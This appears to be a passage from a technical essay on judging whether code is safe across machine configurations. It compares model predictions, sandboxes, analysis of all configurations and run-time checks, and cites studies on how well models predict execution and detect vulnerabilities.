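A prediction made without information about the machine can support at most the claim that the code is safe on the usual machine. That can be enough when a bad run would do little harm, such as when a script only prints a report. Somebody about to run the clean-up script on a laptop needs to know that it is safe on that laptop. A developer who sends it to thousands of users can't inspect their computers, so it has to be safe on every permitted machine.

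The claim that code is safe on every permitted machine is the strictest safety claim, but checking it requires no facts about any particular computer. It is either true or false for the whole set of machines, so hidden configuration doesn't limit how accurately a verifier can judge it. The verifier does need to know the rules by which the code runs and which configurations are permitted.

Whether a script counts as safe depends on which configurations someone decides to permit. If the list includes machines on which `rm` runs a different program, hardly any script counts as safe. A list that is too narrow leaves out computers that people actually use, so the guarantee of safety doesn't apply to them.

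### Four ways to check code

A verifier can have a model predict what the code will do, run the code in a sandbox (an isolated machine or container), analyse it for all configurations at once, or have the program check a condition when it runs. These methods need different information and give different guarantees:

| Method | What it needs | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | The code, its input and every fact about the machine that affects the result | Nothing certain; at best, an accurate probability |
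| Run in a sandbox | A working copy of the environment | What the code did once, with that input and the sandbox's configuration |
| Analysis of all configurations | The code, the rules of the language and the permitted combinations of settings | That a particular type of error cannot occur in any permitted combination |
| Condition checked at run time | The condition that makes a step safe | That the step will not run on a machine where the condition is false |

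Each guarantee also assumes that the tool works correctly. The analysis must cover every case it claims to cover, and the run-time condition must be sufficient for safety.

### A sandbox has its own configuration

Running code in a sandbox avoids a model's reasoning mistakes and gaps in knowledge, because a real computer executes the code. If the code deletes everything, it deletes only what is in the sandbox. But the run shows what happens under the sandbox's configuration, which may differ from that of the server where the code will later run.

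Suppose the sandbox sets `BUILD_DIR` and some of the servers don't. The script passes the test whichever server it is meant for, so a pass doesn't show whether that server sets `BUILD_DIR`. The chance of harm on a random server is still 5%, and the average value of running the script there is still −49.05. Repeating the test in twenty identical sandboxes changes neither figure. In the earlier study of library versions, most of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs passed a check under Python 3.10 but not under 3.12, so testing only in a sandbox with the older version would have missed the failures.

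Testers can vary the sandbox's settings, but large programs have too many combinations to try. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (2016) cites the Linux kernel, which has more than 12,000 build-time options. If each were an independent on-off switch, the number of combinations would have more than 3,600 digits. Testers therefore try a sample. The configurations selected by each method in the comparison contained more than 66% of the known configuration-related faults, so a method could still miss up to about a third of them.

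### Analysing every configuration at once

Some tools can check many configurations without building or running each one. A program in the language C can contain switches that include or leave out parts of the code when a developer builds it. Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors*, use an example from BusyBox, a collection of Unix tools for small devices. With changed names, and shortened, it looks like this:

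```
#if defined(A) && defined(B)
struct account { int id; };
#endif

#if defined(B)
struct account user;
#endif
```

The `struct account { ... }` line defines a type, and the later line creates a variable of that type. The definition is present only if both switches are on, but the variable is present whenever B is on:

| A | B | Type definition | Variable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | absent | absent | builds |
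| on | off | absent | absent | builds |
| on | on | present | present | builds |
| off | on | absent | present | error |

An ordinary compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, examines one row at a time. A developer who always has A on will never see the error. A tool that covers all configurations instead attaches a condition to each piece of code. The definition has the condition "A and B", and the variable has the condition "B". An error occurs when the variable is present and the definition is absent:

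B and not (A and B), which simplifies to B and not A

The tool then tests whether any permitted combination satisfies this formula. Here, the combination with A off and B on does. If the project's rules allowed B only with A, no permitted combination would satisfy the formula, and the tool would have shown that this error can't occur in any permitted build. Thirty independent switches would give over a billion combinations, but the formula for this error would still involve only A and B.

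The guarantee covers only the errors that the tool looks for. Gheyi and colleagues tested one such tool, TypeChef, on 5,000 small C programs. They first compiled each program under every combination of its switches to find out which programs were faulty. TypeChef raised no false alarms but identified only 638 of the 2,665 faulty programs, or 24%. In the setup they used, it checked the code's syntax, but many of the errors involved types and undefined names.

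A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, identified 97.4% of the faulty programs and raised 226 false alarms, mostly by treating a harmless warning as an error. It was less reliable at identifying which combinations failed. When it listed complete combinations, it included only 29.5% of the failing ones. When it gave a condition that left some switches open, such as "B on and A off", the condition covered 99.4% of them. The instructions had asked only for a minimal list, which explains part of the difference. (The programs were also artificial, with a pattern that separated good from faulty ones, but changing that pattern in 200 programs had no clear effect on the model's answers.)

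The same idea works for tests that run code. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) describes modified interpreters that run a test once for all variants of a program. One of them, Varex, tested the website software WordPress and ran code only once when several variants shared it. Someone must still list the options in advance, and the method covers only the inputs in the tests.

### Conditions that the program checks itself

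The clean-up script can also test its own assumption. ShellCheck's *SC2115*, a page from the manual of a tool that finds mistakes in shell scripts, uses Steam's deletion command as its example and recommends a small change. Applied to the clean-up script, the change gives:

`rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR:?}/"*`

The characters `:?` make the shell stop with an error if the variable is missing or empty. The script still gains 1 on 95% of machines, and on the rest it now stops before deleting anything. If stopping has a value of 0, the average value rises from −49.05 to 0.95, and nobody has to predict which machines have the variable.

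ShellCheck doesn't compute values that a script obtains only when it runs, so it can't determine whether `BUILD_DIR` will be empty on a given computer. It can still detect that the line would be dangerous if the variable were empty.

What happens when the condition fails also matters. Androbin (2017), in *Use "${var:?}" to ensure this never expands to /*, changed a similar clean-up command in the tests for Bazel, a tool for building software. Despite the title, the change uses `:-sentinel`, which replaces an empty value with the word `sentinel`, so the command tries to empty a folder called `sentinel` that probably doesn't exist. This also avoids deleting the whole disk, but the script continues without an error, so nobody learns that the variable was empty.

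As in the Steam case, checking that the value isn't empty doesn't protect a real folder that holds somebody's documents. A stricter script could refuse to empty any folder that lacks a marker file only the build program creates.

### Fixing the configuration and limiting the damage

A team can also reduce the number of configurations its code may run in. A container image packages a program with the libraries and system files it needs, and a lockfile lists the exact version of every package to install. For example, `np.uint8(100) + 200` gives 300 in some older versions of NumPy and 44 in NumPy 2.2.0. If the sandbox and the server use the same lockfile with NumPy 2.2.0, both will give 44.

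Neither tool fixes everything. A container normally shares the kernel of the computer that runs it, and it may receive environment variables, files and network access when it starts. `BUILD_DIR` could therefore have a value in the test and be empty on the server, even though both use the same image. The team also has to check that the images are the same, because people can reuse a name such as `latest` for a newer image.

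Running the script from an account that can delete only temporary files limits the damage from a wrong prediction, though the hidden fact is still just as hard to predict. The worst outcome might then be an hour spent rebuilding the program. If this lowers the loss from 1,000 to 5, the expected value of running the script on a random machine is 0.95 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70, and the break-even chance of harm rises from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 6.

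Making an operation reversible has a similar effect. If the system saves a copy of the disk where the script can't reach it, and restoring the copy counts as a loss of 10, running the script is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. This works only if the copy is recent and somebody has tested that it restores. It doesn't help with actions that have effects elsewhere, since restoring a disk won't recall an e-mail or reverse a share trade.

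### How well models judge patches

Researchers have begun to use models in place of some test runs. *World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair* (2026) introduces WorldRepair, which uses Meta's Code World Model to simulate applying a patch (a proposed change to a program) and running the tests. It then ranks the patches by their simulated results. The data were 12,847 changes that made real Python programs faster, drawn from 1,847 code collections.

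WorldRepair ranked the right patch first 77.8% of the time, and its simulated test results agreed with real ones in 91.7% of cases. It reduced the cost of running tests by 72.1% compared with testing every patch. Its false discovery rate was 4.9%, which normally means about one in twenty of the patches it accepted was bad.

Whether a 4.9% error rate is low enough depends on how much harm a bad patch does. By the break-even formula, accepting patches without further tests is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad patch is less than about 19 times the gain from a good one. A patch that merely leaves a slow program slow may meet that condition, but if the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the error rate is about 49 times too high. The researchers conclude that simulation should complement selective testing, not replace it.

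The false discovery rate also depends on what share of the patches are good. Suppose a model accepts 95% of good patches and 5% of bad ones. If half of the patches are good, 5% of those it accepts will be bad. If only one patch in ten is good, 32% of those it accepts will be bad, even though the model is equally good at telling good patches from bad ones in both cases.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked a model whether a patch written by an AI agent would give the same test results as a known correct one. The model could search the project's files but could not run the project or its tests. On 200 patches, half of them correct, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 87.0% of the time when it searched the files without further requirements, and 93.0% of the time when it also had to state its assumptions and trace each test before answering.

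One of their examples shows what searching can achieve. Two patches for Django, a Python framework for websites, were meant to write a year such as 476 with two digits. One of them called `format(476, '04d')`, and a model judged the patches equivalent because it assumed this was Python's built-in `format` function. When it followed the procedure, the model found that the file defined its own `format` function, which expected a date and would crash when given a number.

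In some of the remaining mistakes, the model didn't trace the code fully, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it. In others, the source code of an outside library was unavailable, and the model guessed what a function did from its name. Installing the exact version of the library would have made that code available to read, so these mistakes came from missing information.

### Judging a function without its surroundings

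Research on vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) offers more direct evidence of what happens when a model judges code without the context it needs. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reviewed 81 papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function (a named section of a program) contained a vulnerability.

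The machine learning software TensorFlow has a function that divides by a number called `num_splits`, which other parts of the program supply. This division can crash the program if any of those parts can supply 0, but not if they all rule out 0 first. The function's code is the same in both cases, so reading it alone isn't enough to tell whether this crash can happen.

Risse and colleagues studied how often judging a function's safety depends on code outside it, using 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing them and found that only 151 had actually caused a vulnerability. Recognizing the vulnerability required information from outside the function in all 151 cases. The researchers then took 90 functions labelled as secure and found that they could construct programs in which 82 of them would be vulnerable.

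Most of the missing information was elsewhere in the code, such as the body of another function or the values that callers supply. Only 9 of the 151 cases depended on global variables or build switches, and 2 on the runtime environment, such as whether a certain file existed. Some of the missing functions may also have been in libraries whose version mattered. So the study is mainly evidence about code that the model didn't receive. A verifier with access to the whole program can often find that code, but not a server's settings.

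Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a lower figure in *Graph Is the Verifier*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each of 138 vulnerable functions with a summary of its flaw, and it judged that 99 (71.7%) required evidence from outside the function. The two studies used different samples, and a model that has been told the flaw may overestimate how easily others could see it. But both studies found that most functions needed context.

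Supplying the missing code can correct a wrong judgement. In an example from *VULPO* (2025), a Linux driver uses another function's result without checking whether that function failed and returned nothing. The small model Qwen3-4B consistently judged such code safe when it received only the driver's function. It identified the missing check when the prompt also included the code of the called function.

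However, supplying more code doesn't always help. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that adding the surrounding code to the input of UniXcoder, an older and much smaller model, lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 56.65% to 54.22%. A language model trained to reason about the relevant parts of that code reached 67.78% on the same dataset. Guessing would give about 50%, so even 67.78% is far from reliable.

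A stricter test pairs a vulnerable function with its corrected version and requires the model to judge both correctly. Random guessing succeeds on a quarter of the pairs. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 27.3%, and a specialized model that could look up related code succeeded on 37.8%.

High scores on some older benchmarks don't establish that a model can judge whether code is safe. Risse and colleagues trained a simple program using only how many times each word occurs in a function. On one dataset it reached an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published method. (F1 combines the share of vulnerable functions found with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) Word counts don't show whether a caller rules out zero, so the program must have used other patterns that correlated with the labels.

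### A verdict requires less than an exact output

A verifier doesn't have to predict a script's exact output to judge whether it is safe. For example, it doesn't have to predict which process number the script will print or how many seconds it will take. Many configurations lead to different outputs but the same verdict, so judging safety is often much easier than predicting the exact output.

The results on patches support this reply, since a model can often tell whether a patch passes its tests without predicting every line of output. This ability justifies using models to decide which patches to test first, to discard weak ones, and perhaps to supply rewards in training, where an occasional error may be tolerable.

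But whether code is safe can depend on the same unseen configuration as its output. To judge the clean-up script, a verifier needs to know whether `BUILD_DIR` is empty, though it doesn't need a list of the files that the script will delete. A plausible prediction is enough for version numbers in AgentWorldBench, but it isn't enough here, because a record of a successful clean-up looks plausible for every machine, including those where `BUILD_DIR` is empty.

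### Human reviewers lack the configuration too

A person who reviews a change by reading it often has no more information about the server than a model does. With the same information, both have the same maximum accuracy, so it would be unreasonable to reject a model for lacking information that the human reviewer also lacks.

This supports using a model for reviews that people now do from the text alone, provided its mistakes are no more frequent or serious than theirs, but not removing the tests, gradual releases and backups that protect against a reviewer's mistakes. A human reviewer may also be able to log in to the server or ask the colleague who maintains it, so a fair comparison requires giving the model similar access.

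A widely used model that wrongly assumes every server sets `BUILD_DIR` may also approve the same kind of script at thousands of companies, while an engineer who makes that mistake affects only the code they review.

### Some errors are visible in the text

A model doesn't need the configuration to detect a misspelled name, a division by a literal zero or a deletion command with an unchecked variable. A model can be useful for a first review for such errors, as the predictor in *MLE-World* was for syntax errors, and it can also suggest corrections.

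A model can reject code on much weaker evidence than it needs to approve it. One permitted configuration that leads to harm is a good reason to stop the clean-up script, and a model can find that configuration from the text. Approving the script for every permitted machine requires ruling out harm on all of them, and a model's failure to find an error does not rule it out.

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1,000, stopping a script would be worthwhile even if 499 out of 500 warnings were false. In practice, though, people stop reading warnings that are nearly always wrong. A verifier that rejected every function that could be dangerous in some imaginable program would have rejected 82 of the 90 "secure" functions in the study by Risse and colleagues.

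Risse and colleagues suggest that a model state the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Someone can then check whether the real program meets those conditions. GPT-OSS-20B had better coverage when it described failing builds by a condition, which is some evidence that models can do this, at least for short programs. For the clean-up script, a model could report that the deletion is safe only if `BUILD_DIR` names the build folder. A developer could then add that test to the script, to run on each machine before anything is deleted.
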